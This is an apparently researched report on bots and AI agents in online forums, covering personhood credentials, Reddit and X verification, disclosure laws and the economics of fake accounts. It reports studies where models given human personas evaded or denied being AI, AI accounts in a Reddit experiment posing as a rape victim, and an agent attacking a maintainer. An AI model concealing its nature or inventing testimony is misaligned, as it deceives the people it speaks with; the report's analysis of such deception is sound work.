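Idena partly solved the voting problem by making it cheaper to run accounts as a declared group, with each group getting only one vote. Large groups ended up with 61% of the accounts but 2.4% of the votes. This worked because the operators cared more about money than votes, but someone trying to fake public support would have no reason to declare the group.

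Adler and colleagues claim only that credentials make it difficult to get many accounts, and the prices partly support this claim. Fifty World IDs at $30 each would cost $1,500, more than a hundred times the price of fifty American phone verifications. That would deter a spammer who expects to earn a few cents from each account, but it is a small expense for a government or a large company.

### People who cannot or will not enrol

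A forum that requires a credential shuts out everyone who lacks one. Access to World ID depends partly on where people live. Only about 1.1 million of its users were in North America in early 2026, and the company was still adding Orbs so that most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles would be within ten minutes of one. Someone in a small town may have to travel for hours to reach one. Early Orbs also apparently had particular trouble scanning the eyes of Asian users, according to OODA Loop.

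Other people could enrol but don't want to. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) argues against handing over biometric data at all, because nobody can change their eyes after a leak. People who fear their government have similar reasons to avoid a state-issued credential, and people without identity documents may be unable to get one.

Measures against resale can make exclusion worse. In Berlin, World told its staff to ask people why they wanted a scan and to reject those without a satisfactory answer. Staff once turned away three refugees because they suspected a group was paying them. The suspicion may have been right, but the refugees were real, distinct people, which is all a proof of personhood is supposed to establish.

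Adler and colleagues list fair access among the four main risks of their proposal. They propose having several issuers, so that someone without a passport could use a biometric scan instead, or vice versa. This helps, but it also loosens the limit on how many accounts each person can have, as already described.

### The power of issuers and websites

Unlinkable pseudonyms limit what issuers and websites can learn about people, but issuers can still refuse anyone and websites can still demand whatever they choose. An issuer that cancels or declines to renew a credential could lock its holder out of every service that relies on it, and the holder may have no way to appeal. A website that accepts a selfie can later ask for an iris scan.

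An issuer's legal trouble can also disrupt service for its users. Yoti, another identity company, decided to stop offering its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10, 2026, after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reports that existing users could keep the app but would get no more updates unless Yoti won its appeal. The fine may well have been justified, but it also left people who had relied on the app worse off.

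INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that an authoritarian government that controlled the Orbs could use them to track people across borders. World argues that its proofs reveal very little. Its April 2026 version generates a one-time token for each verification, so websites cannot track someone by comparing tokens. Biometric Update quotes a critic, Duffy, who worries about "latent surveillance", meaning tracking abilities that designers build into technical standards or widely used login services. Duffy wants laws as well as technical design to protect privacy, and considers Utah's state-endorsed digital identity programme a better model.

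These objections apply less to systems that keep no biometric records and more to systems that few people can refuse. An optional badge on a dating profile gives its issuer little power, but the issuer would have considerable power if people needed the badge to comment on a proposed law.

### Errors, theft and recovery

According to World's white paper, determined attackers may fool an Orb or take control of it. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe how an attacker might do this with stolen iris data. The attacker would present a copy of the victim's iris to an Orb, claim to have lost the old credential and receive a new one, and the victim's credential would stop working. This is much harder than stealing a password because the attacker needs both the data and a way past the Orb's sensors, but the victim can't change their irises afterward.

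The people and computers around an Orb are easier to attack than the Orb itself. In 2023, hackers installed malware on several Orb operators' devices and got into a website that showed sign-ups and earnings. The site did not require a second login step. World said the hackers had not reached any biometric data.

Losing a phone can also cause problems. World's older credentials were tied to one device, but since April 2026 users have been able to have several keys, replace a lost one and restore an account, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Coinlive reports that they can also name a "recovery agent" to help if they lose their keys. An agent who can restore an account might also be able to take it over.

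A good recovery process could also make resale less attractive, because a credential is worth less to a buyer if the seller can return to an Orb, reclaim it and cut the buyer off. Idena's locked money made its accounts risky to buy in a similar way. World mentioned a new recovery process when Gizmodo asked about the black market. But recovery would not stop people from renting out their credentials, because they won't want to reclaim them while the payments continue.

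### Letting an AI agent use a credential

Holders can also hand their credentials to an AI agent instead of another person, which may be perfectly legal and within a forum's rules.

One proposal is to give the agent its own credential that also identifies the person responsible for it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, call this a delegated identity. Suppose Ines from the previous section lets an agent take part in her planning forum. Her wallet could issue a token that identifies the agent as acting for the member with tag 2 and allows it to reply in one thread until Friday. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second agent's token can only have the same permissions or fewer.

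If an AI agent carried a token linking it to a verified member, a reader would see something like "AI agent acting for a verified member". The forum could also recognise that ten agents belonged to one member and count them as one voice. When an agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, such a token would have given him someone to complain about, and the project could have banned the person behind the agent without knowing their name.

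The label would not show whether Ines had read the post, who was paying her, or whether the agent was following her instructions. Otsuka and colleagues point out that verifying what an agent is does not guarantee what it will do. Existing standards work fairly well when one person delegates to one agent, but not when the delegation passes through a chain of agents across several organisations. No jurisdiction has settled who is liable when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

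World is working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on a narrower tool that checks whether a real person approved certain actions by an AI system. On a forum, this could show that someone approved a particular comment, but a person can approve hundreds of comments without reading them.

All these schemes depend on people being honest about using agents. If Ines gives the agent her own login, it looks like an ordinary forum member. Even businesses with nothing to hide often don't give agents their own identities. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Agent credentials would mainly help forums that want to admit declared agents on fair terms.

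### Would it be better to have no credential?

Some critics want better issuers or safer storage, while others reject the whole idea. Buterin (2023), in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, lists the general objections: the systems will leak private information, make it harder to use the internet anonymously and give authoritarian governments a new way to coerce people. On this view, it is better to tolerate some bots in a discussion than to make people get permission to speak. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* called the project "a solution in search of its problem". That criticism is weaker now because machines that pass as people have become a real problem.

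Adler and colleagues reply that refusing credentials may not preserve the open internet. If AI-run accounts overwhelm websites, institutions may turn to systems that link people's legal names to everything they do online. They cite a 2024 proposal by two Chinese government bodies for a national system of this kind. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI and one at a16z crypto, which has invested in World, so they had ties to companies with an interest in the question. But the paper recommends no particular system, and its warning is plausible, since checking everyone's passport is the simplest response to large numbers of bots.

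The warning supports credentials only if they replace identity checks. Credentials could also make identity checks more acceptable by getting people used to proving something about themselves before they may speak. Adler and colleagues suggest that governments decide which services should accept a personhood credential instead of an identity document. Without such a rule, websites could ask for both.

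## What do platforms and the law require of bots?

Reddit and X ask members to prove that they are people only when software flags their accounts as possible bots. Lawmakers have mostly chosen instead to make the people behind a bot declare it.

### Reddit's labels and checks

Reddit's March 2026 policy treats accounts differently depending on whether they are declared as automated. Declared bots get a label on their profiles. Help Net Security describes two labels: "Developer Platform App" for programs built with Reddit's own tools and "App" for other automated accounts. Reddit notified accounts it had already identified as automated, asked developers to register the rest, and encouraged people to keep separate accounts for themselves and their software.

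That last piece of advice matters because the label applies to the whole account. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), a volunteer moderator who uses a script for repetitive chores could be labelled an app even if they write every comment by hand.

If an undeclared account behaves like a bot, for instance by posting very fast, Reddit may ask it to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails. Reddit says these requests will be rare. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks started with passkeys and Face ID, Apple's face recognition, and that Reddit was considering World ID. Reddit regards government documents as a last resort, for countries such as Britain and Australia whose laws require them.

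Reddit also removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before other users see them. PPC Land corrected its article to say that this figure is long-standing, so it isn't evidence that the new policy works. At that rate Reddit removes some 36 million accounts a year, against 121 million daily users, and most are presumably throwaway accounts that it catches soon after they open. The figure doesn't show how many bots Reddit misses or how many of the removed accounts belonged to people, though even 1% would be 1,000 accounts a day.

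Reddit does not ban posts that a person writes with AI, though individual communities can. Huffman called such writing annoying but expects it to be part of how people communicate. The policy seems sensible, because a ban on AI wording would affect many real people. However, a post from an account that has passed every check may still be worded entirely by AI.

### Why a passkey cannot count people

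A passkey replaces a password with two matching cryptographic keys. The phone keeps the private key and gives Reddit the public one. To check the account, Reddit sends a random challenge. The phone asks its owner for a fingerprint, a face or a PIN, then signs the challenge with the private key. Reddit checks the signature with the public key. The fingerprint never leaves the phone, so Reddit learns that somebody unlocked a device but not who it was.

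The phone creates a new pair of keys for each account, which stops websites from using passkeys to track people but also stops Reddit from counting how many people are behind its accounts. Someone with fifty accounts can keep fifty passkeys on one phone, and Reddit will see fifty unrelated keys. If each check takes ten seconds, confirming all fifty accounts takes about eight minutes. A personhood credential prevents one person from confirming several accounts on the same forum, because the second account would need a tag that the first is already using.

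A passkey doesn't prove for certain that a person was present. Some password managers hold passkeys in software, and a determined operator could write a program that signs the challenge without anyone touching a device. Reddit itself says, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, that passkeys offer "no proof of individuality" and show only that "a human probably did something".

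### Selfies and waving hands on X

X introduced a similar check in October 2026. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) quotes X as saying that "unusual or automated-looking activity" may lead to a "quick liveness check". According to Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026), users can record a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader. X also plans to let them wave a hand at the camera.

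A liveness check doesn't necessarily show whether the same person took another check. X could compare selfie videos to find accounts that share a face, but it would then have to keep a database of its users' faces. X learns from Face ID only that a phone recognised someone its owner had enrolled. A waving hand reveals less about a person than a selfie does, so it is worse for finding duplicates.

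Like a CAPTCHA, these checks don't show who writes an account's next post. They should still hinder someone who runs thousands of accounts, because a person has to be available each time X flags one, but they are a much smaller problem for someone who runs fifty.

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where each account is based, which can expose an account that claims to be in Texas but posts from another continent. Travel can make the location misleading, and an operator can disguise it by routing the connection through another country.

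X has also announced large removals. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reports that in July X removed accounts that used AI to reply automatically. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that engaging with users "without a human in the loop" went against the company's mission. Users were pleased, but one wrote that it felt as if millions were left. In August, X identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which posted content against AI, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. These totals show that X can find many bots, but they are poor evidence that bots are becoming rarer, since a platform with more bots has more to remove. Hutchinson cites reports that X's bot problem has got worse under Musk.

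Digg is the clearest example of failure. The recently relaunched site, an early rival of Reddit that ranked links by members' votes, closed in March 2026 after failing to contain its bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*. A new site that ranks links by votes is an easy target because fake accounts can outnumber its few real members, and few members have a history that others can check. Older platforms have more protection, so Digg's closure does not show that they will close too.

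### What happens to people who are flagged by mistake

Someone whom Reddit wrongly suspects of being a bot can usually clear this up in seconds with a passkey. This is better than removing suspects outright because mistakes do less harm, but it works only if someone will listen to people who can't pass the check.

Many liveness checks ask users to blink, smile or turn their heads, which some people with facial differences cannot do. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) reports that India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to blink-based checks in 2025. One commercial product wrongly rejected 0.14% of people in a laboratory test, but its certificate gives no separate figure for people with facial differences. Because the group is so small, its failure rate could be high even when the average is low. X offers a choice of several methods, which should help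 these users.

The appeals process can be worse than the check. A Reddit user quoted by PPC Land lost her Instagram account after Instagram's software flagged her as a bot. She sent in videos of herself but didn't get the account back, and she found no human to appeal to. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same problem more widely on Facebook and Instagram, where AI often handles appeals against AI's mistakes. People who fail Google's selfie check twice can try again, but they have to wait 30 days, according to Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*.

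Reddit's plan to count members' reports as evidence, including informal comments that call someone a bot, could also be abused. Users worried that opponents would report people with unpopular views to trigger checks, and Huffman's announcement gave no specific safeguards against this. Reddit could reduce the risk by letting reports prompt a closer look at an account's activity but not trigger a check by themselves.

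Many Reddit users liked the labels but strongly resisted verification. CyberInsider's *Reddit to crack down on AI bots while protecting user anonymity* reports that some threatened to leave if checks endangered their anonymity. Such threats are easy to make and don't show how many people left.

### Automated activity is also activity

Platforms have commercial reasons to remove bots. Reddit sold $690 million of advertising in the last quarter of 2025, and advertisers want people to see their ads. AI companies pay Reddit for its discussions because people wrote them. One investor quoted by PPC Land argued that all of the value of Reddit's data comes from human opinions.

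Bots post, vote and provoke replies, which makes a platform look busier. Biometric Update repeats a suspicion that some bots on Reddit post questions to generate more training data for AI, though nobody has shown that Reddit encourages this. PYMNTS notes that each additional check that deters bots also deters some of the real users a platform needs to grow.

The conflict is easier to see at X, which earns money directly from automation. Social Media Today reports that X charges outside developers based on how much they use its API. X also lets businesses create chatbot accounts that take bookings and answer queries by private message. These accounts have no password or login, so only software can operate them, and each has an "automated by @owner" tag that points to the business. Social Media Today said it was unclear whether X would count them as active users.

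A platform can consistently sell labelled chatbots and remove hidden ones, but its interest in finding a hidden bot depends on what the bot does. Crude spam annoys people and drives them away, so platforms benefit from removing it. A well-written agent that starts lively arguments keeps people on the site, and nobody complains about it. The platform therefore has less reason to look for that agent, even though the agent does more than spam to mislead people about whom they are talking to. Only platforms hold the login records, so outsiders cannot easily check how hard they are looking.

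### What the disclosure laws cover

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to tell people about AI, separate from the machine-readable marking discussed earlier. Both have applied since August 2026.

Under Article 50(1), companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. The rule doesn't apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. That exception might cover a help window called "AI assistant", but it would not cover an AI that posts in a forum under an ordinary human name.

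Article 50(4) requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake, or who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that the content is AI-generated. Text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

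The editorial exemption follows the same reasoning as LessWrong's old rule that members must vouch for what they post. A newspaper that checks an AI-written article and can be sued over it gives readers more protection than a label would. But the exemption does not require that readers can see who is responsible. A lobbying firm that readers have never heard of could have an employee approve a stream of AI-written articles and publish them without a label.

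California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is older and narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content, but only if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The law allows bots that are clearly disclosed. It defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".

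The two laws treat some ordinary cases quite differently.

| Case | EU AI Act | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot poses as a human salesperson | Disclosure required | Disclosure required if it deceives customers to make a sale |
| An agent poses as a resident in a debate about a proposed regulation | Disclosure required in conversation | Probably not covered, as there is no sale or election |
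| Someone has a chatbot write a comment, reads it and posts it | No disclosure required | Not covered, because a person runs the account |
| An editor checks and publishes an AI-written news article | No disclosure required | Not covered |

The second row is the most important for public discussion, and California's law probably doesn't cover it. Newer American laws don't cover it, because they mainly concern businesses and their customers. Maine requires a business to tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot that a reasonable person might mistake for a human. Utah requires many businesses to disclose that they use AI when a customer clearly asks. New York and California have rules for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, and California lets people sue if a violation harms them.

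China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover more of the steps between the model and the reader. AI services must add a visible label to text that could mislead the public and a hidden label to the metadata of the files they produce. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Social platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label, the platform must mark the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares it, or as suspected AI-generated when the platform detects signs of it. The hidden label is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a comment box, so for ordinary replies the system relies on honest users and text detectors.

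### Who can punish an operator nobody can find?

The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 50. That is a serious threat to a company with an office and a bank account, but it means little to someone running an open-weight model abroad through borrowed internet addresses. Authorities would have to notice the bot, get the platform's records, and find the operator, whom those records may not identify. California's law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcers have to rely on other laws. It also expressly places no duty on platforms.

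Regulators can reach the platforms more easily. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks to society, including manipulation through fake or automated accounts, and allows fines of up to 6% of turnover. This puts pressure on the platforms, which have the best evidence. Too much pressure could encourage them to remove doubtful accounts first and deal with mistakes later.

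China can find bot operators more easily because its platforms must verify users' real identities. That requirement harms people who need to speak anonymously, a harm that personhood credentials are meant to avoid.

A disclosure law can still be useful even if it catches few anonymous operators. It gives honest businesses a common rule and stops firms from openly selling undisclosed bots as a legitimate service. It also gives prosecutors a charge to bring when an operation is discovered for some other reason. But if most honest bots carry labels, people may come to trust unlabelled accounts more, including the dishonest bots among them.

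### Do models admit to being AI when asked?

Readers would depend less on operators if the model itself answered truthfully. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model should always say it is an AI when someone directly asks. The model could still play a role. A game character may answer yes to "Are you the captain of the starship?", but should step out of the role if the player asks whether it is human.

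They tested six models in text, including GPT-4o and several open-weight ones. Each model received 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 different sets of instructions, with ten repetitions of each combination, for a total of 7,000 tests per model. GPT-4o also classified all the answers, including its own, and it agreed with human judges on 99% of a sample of 200.

| What the model had been told | How often it said it was an AI |
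|---|---|
| To be a helpful assistant | Almost always, for most models |
| To be a named person, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Less than half the time, for most models |
| The same, and never to break character | Less often still |
| The same, and never to say it is an AI | Less than 1.5% of the time, for every model |

Evasive answers counted as failures, so a low score does not mean that a model always claimed to be human. Still, in the second row, giving the models a name and an age was enough to lower the score, even though nobody had told them to hide anything. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found a similar drop with less direct questions. When models had to explain where their expertise came from, they mentioned being an AI in over 99% of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36% when given a professional role such as neurosurgeon.

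Gausen and colleagues also tried starting the instructions for two of the systems with an order to disclose that they were AIs when asked. When later instructions told the models to hide this, they disclosed it less than 25% of the time, and often not at all. The researchers suggest training models to treat disclosure as a rule that an operator cannot change, or adding a filter that recognises the question and corrects the answer.

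The experiment used single questions in English. *RealityTest* (2026), a later benchmark built on situations that people had reported, criticises it for relying on a small set of artificial queries. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may well answer differently. Still, the results show that a reader could not rely on the answer from widely used models.

Better training would help most where a business gives its chatbot a friendly name and doesn't think about disclosure. Users can retrain open-weight models, so Gausen and colleagues are too optimistic about those models when they argue that disclosure built into a model is the only kind of label a business or operator can't simply remove. Even with a closed model, the operator's own software controls which messages reach the model and which answers get posted, so it can filter out questions about whether the account is a bot. On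 a forum, an account that doesn't answer looks like a person who has logged off, and people who only read a thread never ask.

### Should it be a crime to fake a person?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted the law to go much further. In his 2023 Atlantic essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, he argued that making or distributing digital people who pass for real should be a crime, as it is with counterfeit money.

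Dennett argued that we naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as someone with beliefs and wishes, and can't easily stop. Counterfeit money harms even people who never handle it, because it makes everyone less willing to accept a banknote. Dennett thought counterfeit people would similarly damage the trust that conversation depends on. He considered this worse than counterfeit money because democracy requires citizens' informed consent, and whoever controlled enough counterfeit people could distract and frighten the public into giving up its freedom.

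Dennett also took his remedy from banknotes, many of which carry a pattern that stops scanners and photocopiers from copying them. He proposed that AI companies add a similar mark to their output, and that makers of phones and computers install software to warn people when it detects one. Companies would be strictly liable for misuse of their systems, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness or bad intent. He also wanted executives and technicians to face long prison sentences. The severe penalties were meant to make companies and their insurers careful before anything went wrong.

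Unlike the disclosure laws, this doesn't depend on finding the anonymous operator, because it puts the burden on model makers, whom the authorities can find. But counterfeit people are harder to detect than counterfeit money. A central bank issues banknotes and knows what a real one looks like, and a shopkeeper can hold one to the light. People have no issuer who could verify them, and a watermark in text disappears when another model rewrites it. Strict liability would probably also end the release of capable open-weight models, since their makers can't control what users do with them. Dennett might have accepted that, but people would still have the copies already released.

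The free speech objection is strongest in the United States. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A rule that bots must be labelled doesn't require the operator's name, but enforcing it can still lead people to reveal who they are. A real person accused of being a bot has to prove otherwise, and the easiest proof is often their identity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this problem in 2018 against an early version of California's law, which would have made platforms act on reports of unlabelled bots. Legislators removed that part. Private proofs of personhood weaken the objection, though only for people who can get one.

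A badly drafted ban could also catch people who need AI to take part. Someone who cannot type for long might give an AI a few words and have it write the full reply. The reply would still express a real person's opinion, and a compulsory label could reveal a disability or lead others to dismiss the comment. Dennett criticized invented people, not writing aids, and California's definition of a bot shows one way to separate the two. But under that definition, an operator who glances at each of 500 posts before approving it could claim to be the person behind them all.

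A narrower offence would avoid much of this. It could apply to people who knowingly use software to present invented people as real participants in order to influence a public decision or get someone's money. It would not apply to the disabled commenter, the labelled chatbot or the character in a game. It would also cover the operator of the fake resident, whom California's current law probably misses, but would not make that operator easier to find.

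## Which measure stops which kind of deception?

An operator who fakes a crowd from abroad can ignore a disclosure law but may struggle to get a thousand personhood credentials. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a thread can easily have a credential and may never have heard of the law. The table compares four measures across five cases, assuming that the forum requires every member to pass the credential or liveness check and that moderators can search for watermarks. Most moderators can't do that today.

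| Who is posting | Text watermark | Personhood credential | Liveness check | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator with a swarm of agents on an open-weight model | Nothing to find | Sharply limits the number of accounts | Slows the operator down | The operator ignores it |
| A casual user pasting text from a commercial chatbot | Likely to show up in long, unedited text | The user passes | The user passes | Works if the user knows the rule and follows it |
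| An operator renting real people's credentials | Shows up only if the operator's model adds one | The accounts pass, at a price | The accounts pass if their owners turn up | The operator ignores it |
| An honest person who writes with AI help | May flag them | Helps them | They usually pass | Readers may dismiss them |
| A dissident who cannot safely show identity to anyone | Usually irrelevant | Shuts them out | Depends on the check | Asks nothing of them |

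Watermarks are more likely to identify the casual user and the honest writer than the swarm, which is nearly the reverse of what a moderator would want. The swarm's operator runs the model and can leave out the watermarking step, while the other two used a company's chatbot and had no reason to hide it. Because a watermark is evidence only about the text, it can't distinguish someone who posts a chatbot's answer unread from someone who spent an hour checking one. A disclosure rule does a little better, because people can explain how they used the AI, but it works only for those willing to follow it.

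A credential is evidence of how many people are taking part, so it limits the swarm without anyone having to recognise AI writing. It can also protect people who depend on AI. Adler and colleagues describe a man who can no longer speak fluently and makes phone calls with an AI version of his voice. Companies that screen out AI voices to stop scammers keep rejecting his calls. A watermark in the audio would make this worse, but a credential would show that a real person was calling.

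The rented accounts pass because a different person is behind each credential. The deception is about whose opinions the accounts express, and neither a credential nor a liveness check tests that. A liveness check is evidence only about the moment when someone takes it.

Unlocking a phone is the weakest check but the safest for a dissident, because it reveals almost nothing about them. A selfie video shows the platform their face, and a personhood credential requires them to identify themselves to an issuer. Even a watermark can affect them, because they might have a chatbot reword every post so that nobody recognises their style.

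### What $10,000 buys

Suppose an operator has $10,000 to make an opinion look popular. The next table illustrates this case, using average phone verification prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge and an assumed $20 rent for a credential.

| What the operator buys | Price each | Accounts for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications for X or Instagram | $0.10 | 100,000 |
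| The same, if only 21% work | $0.48 | 21,000 |
| Verifications for WhatsApp | $1.02 | 9,800 |
| Verifications with Japanese phone numbers | $4.93 | 2,000 |
| Rented personhood credentials | $20 | 500 |

The prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper that introduced it, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

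The 21% success rate comes from American Facebook accounts, so it is only a rough guide for X and Instagram. The researchers attribute much of the difference between sellers to the type of phone number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but platforms can often recognise and block them, while a number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's. The operator would also have to pay for the language model and for internet connections that don't help platforms detect the accounts.

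The $20 figure is much less certain. Gizmodo reported a price of $30 in 2023, but Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* points out that the original report did not establish whether the scans on offer were genuine or had worked. World told The Block that people had been paid to sign up for credentials that then went to somebody else's app. That describes a one-time sale, whereas a rented credential has to be paid for repeatedly.

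Idena is a better guide to the rent. An operator there who wanted to make money could pay an account's owner no more than the $2 to $14 the account earned per round, and the owner might accept much less. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate a median wage of $0.72 an hour in Indonesia, so half an hour of puzzles at that wage would cost an operator 36 cents. If credentials rented for $2, the $10,000 would buy 5,000 voices. At $20 a month, it would buy 500 voices for one month, or about 40 for a year.

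### Would 500 voices still dominate?

Suppose the operator adds 500 rented accounts to a forum of 2,000 real people, and so controls a fifth of the accounts. If everyone votes in a poll, the operator can overturn any majority smaller than 62.5% of the real members. For example, if the real members vote 1,200 to 800, the rented accounts can make the losing side win 1,300 to 1,200.

In most forums, only a minority of members join any one discussion. If 200 genuine members and all 500 rented accounts comment on a proposal, the operator controls 71% of the commenting accounts and could easily dominate the forum, even though every account belongs to a different real person.

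Credentials would still have made a difference. Without them, the operator could have used 100,000 cheap accounts to control 98% of the membership and win any vote. Credentials also protect large forums much better than small ones. To control a fifth of the accounts in a forum with a million real members, the operator would need another 250,000 accounts. These would cost $25,000 at ten cents each without credentials, but $5 million at $20 each with them, and recruiting that many people would be hard to keep secret.

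### Which combinations are worth having

Credentials probably work best alongside a search for accounts that act together. The search may reveal that rented accounts share a purpose, which moderators can't learn from the credentials. Once moderators ban an account, the forum can refuse the same person's credential if they come back. If moderators remove 50 of the 500 accounts, the operator has to recruit 50 new people to replace them, at a cost of $1,000. Replacing 50 phone-verified accounts would cost $5. The search can still mistake a real campaign for a fake one, and a wrongful ban is harder to escape when the forum can recognise the person's credential.

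A limit on how often each member can post also works well with credentials, since an operator can get around either one alone.

Repeated liveness checks raise an operator's costs, because the operator has to keep paying the person behind a credential instead of buying it once, but they also interrupt every honest member. Idena announced its puzzle rounds in advance, which presumably helped operators gather their recruits. Unannounced checks would be harder for operators to staff, but they would also come when some honest members were asleep or at work.

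A forum could also pick members at random to decide a question. Out of 100 members drawn from the 2,500 accounts, about 20 would belong to the operator, compared with 71% among volunteers. Random selection needs credentials, because otherwise the operator could fill the list with cheap accounts. It also helps only if most of those selected take part. If most real members ignore the invitation and all the rented ones accept, the operator regains its advantage.

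Some combinations add much more cost than protection:

- **A state-issued credential and a passport upload.** If the issuer has already checked the passport, a second check barely improves the count of people, and it tells the forum everyone's name.
- **A credential and a phone code.** An operator who can rent a credential for $20 will hardly notice another ten cents.
- **A watermark search and a text detector.** Together they find more AI writing than either does alone, because a detector can flag text that has no mark. But they also give the honest writer two ways to fail, and neither helps to count people.

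Requiring credentials from two issuers is a less obvious mistake. Suppose 80% of people can get a credential from each issuer, and getting one doesn't affect the chance of getting the other. If the forum requires both, only 64% of people can join. The swarm's operator is barely hindered, because the people who rent out their credentials can enrol with both issuers. If the forum accepts either credential, 96% can join, but 64% could open two accounts. A discussion forum should usually accept either, since a limit of two accounts per person still keeps out most of a swarm.

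Disclosure rules and credentials can support each other when honest people use AI agents. Under the rule, people declare their agents, and the credential lets the forum suspend the owner if an agent misbehaves. Adler and colleagues argue that this could work even if linking an agent to a credential is voluntary, because owners with nothing to hide would have good reason to do it, and people would learn to be suspicious of agents without one. Economists call this "unraveling", because each person who discloses makes those who don't look worse.

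The argument assumes that every honest participant can get a credential. That may be reasonable for businesses that run agents, but readers who apply the same reasoning to people will also distrust dissidents who lack one. Adler and colleagues warn that readers might discount people who choose not to verify themselves.

### What stronger proof asks of people

Stronger proof that a participant is one real person requires people to give up more privacy, have access to more documents or equipment, and place more trust in an issuer. Unlocking a phone requires very little of this, but it doesn't show how many people are behind a set of accounts. A credential gives much better evidence of that, but only if an issuer has first checked something scarce, such as a passport or an iris.

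Phone verification involves the same trade-off. Japan's photo ID rules for SIM cards help make phone verification, and therefore fake accounts, expensive there, but they also make it harder for anyone to have an anonymous phone number.

A country may also get little in return for this loss of privacy. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The University of Cambridge researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an operator can register accounts in a cheap country and use them to discuss another country's election.

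A forum could avoid issuers by charging $20 to join. The operator with $10,000 could then open 500 accounts, the same as with rented credentials. But $20 is several days' wages for some people, and most ways of paying online reveal a name. Adler and colleagues also point out that fees don't stop abuse that earns more than the fee.

Access to credentials is unequal too. Adler and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that about 850 million people have no official identification. They also warn that a hostile government could deny its critics credentials, or block the import of equipment that a foreign issuer needs. A dissident in such a country might have a passport but no issuer they could safely show it to.

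Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials exclude fewer people if a service requires them only for extra features. A forum could let anyone, including the dissident, read and post without a credential, but count only verified members' votes in its polls. The operator could also post from unverified accounts, so the forum would have to limit how many unverified posts appear on its front page. If a swarm posts 99 unverified comments for each one by the dissident, and the limit leaves room for only one, chosen at random, the dissident's comment will be hidden 99 times out of 100.

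## What do hidden machine participants do to public discussion?

Keeping fake participants out costs money, reduces privacy and excludes some real people, so it matters how much harm the fakes do. One view is that they need not do any, because a good argument in a comment about a new bus lane is just as good if a machine wrote it. In logic textbooks, rejecting a claim merely because of its source is called the genetic fallacy.

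This is right about arguments readers can check for themselves, and a bot may even improve a discussion. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports an experiment in which 70% of the participants who had a bot in their network chose to follow it at least once, and those who did tended to move closer to the truth. But unlike most covert operators, the experiment's designers wanted people to be better informed.

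### What readers learn from who is speaking

People also use discussions to find out how many others agree, which can be good evidence if the others made up their own minds. Suppose a forum is debating whether a road junction is dangerous, and each resident's judgment is right 60% of the time. Each independent opinion multiplies the odds in favor of its side by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If seven residents call the junction dangerous and three call it safe, a reader who began undecided should put the odds that it is dangerous at 1.5⁴, about 5 to 1, or 84%. If an operator then adds ten accounts that call it safe, a reader who takes all 20 for independent residents should put the chance that it is dangerous at only 8%, although nobody has offered any new evidence.

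Much of what people say online is testimony that others usually can't check. When someone writes that a landlord kept their deposit, the claim is evidence only because it comes from the person it happened to. In the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment, AI accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, giving testimony that didn't come from anyone's experience.

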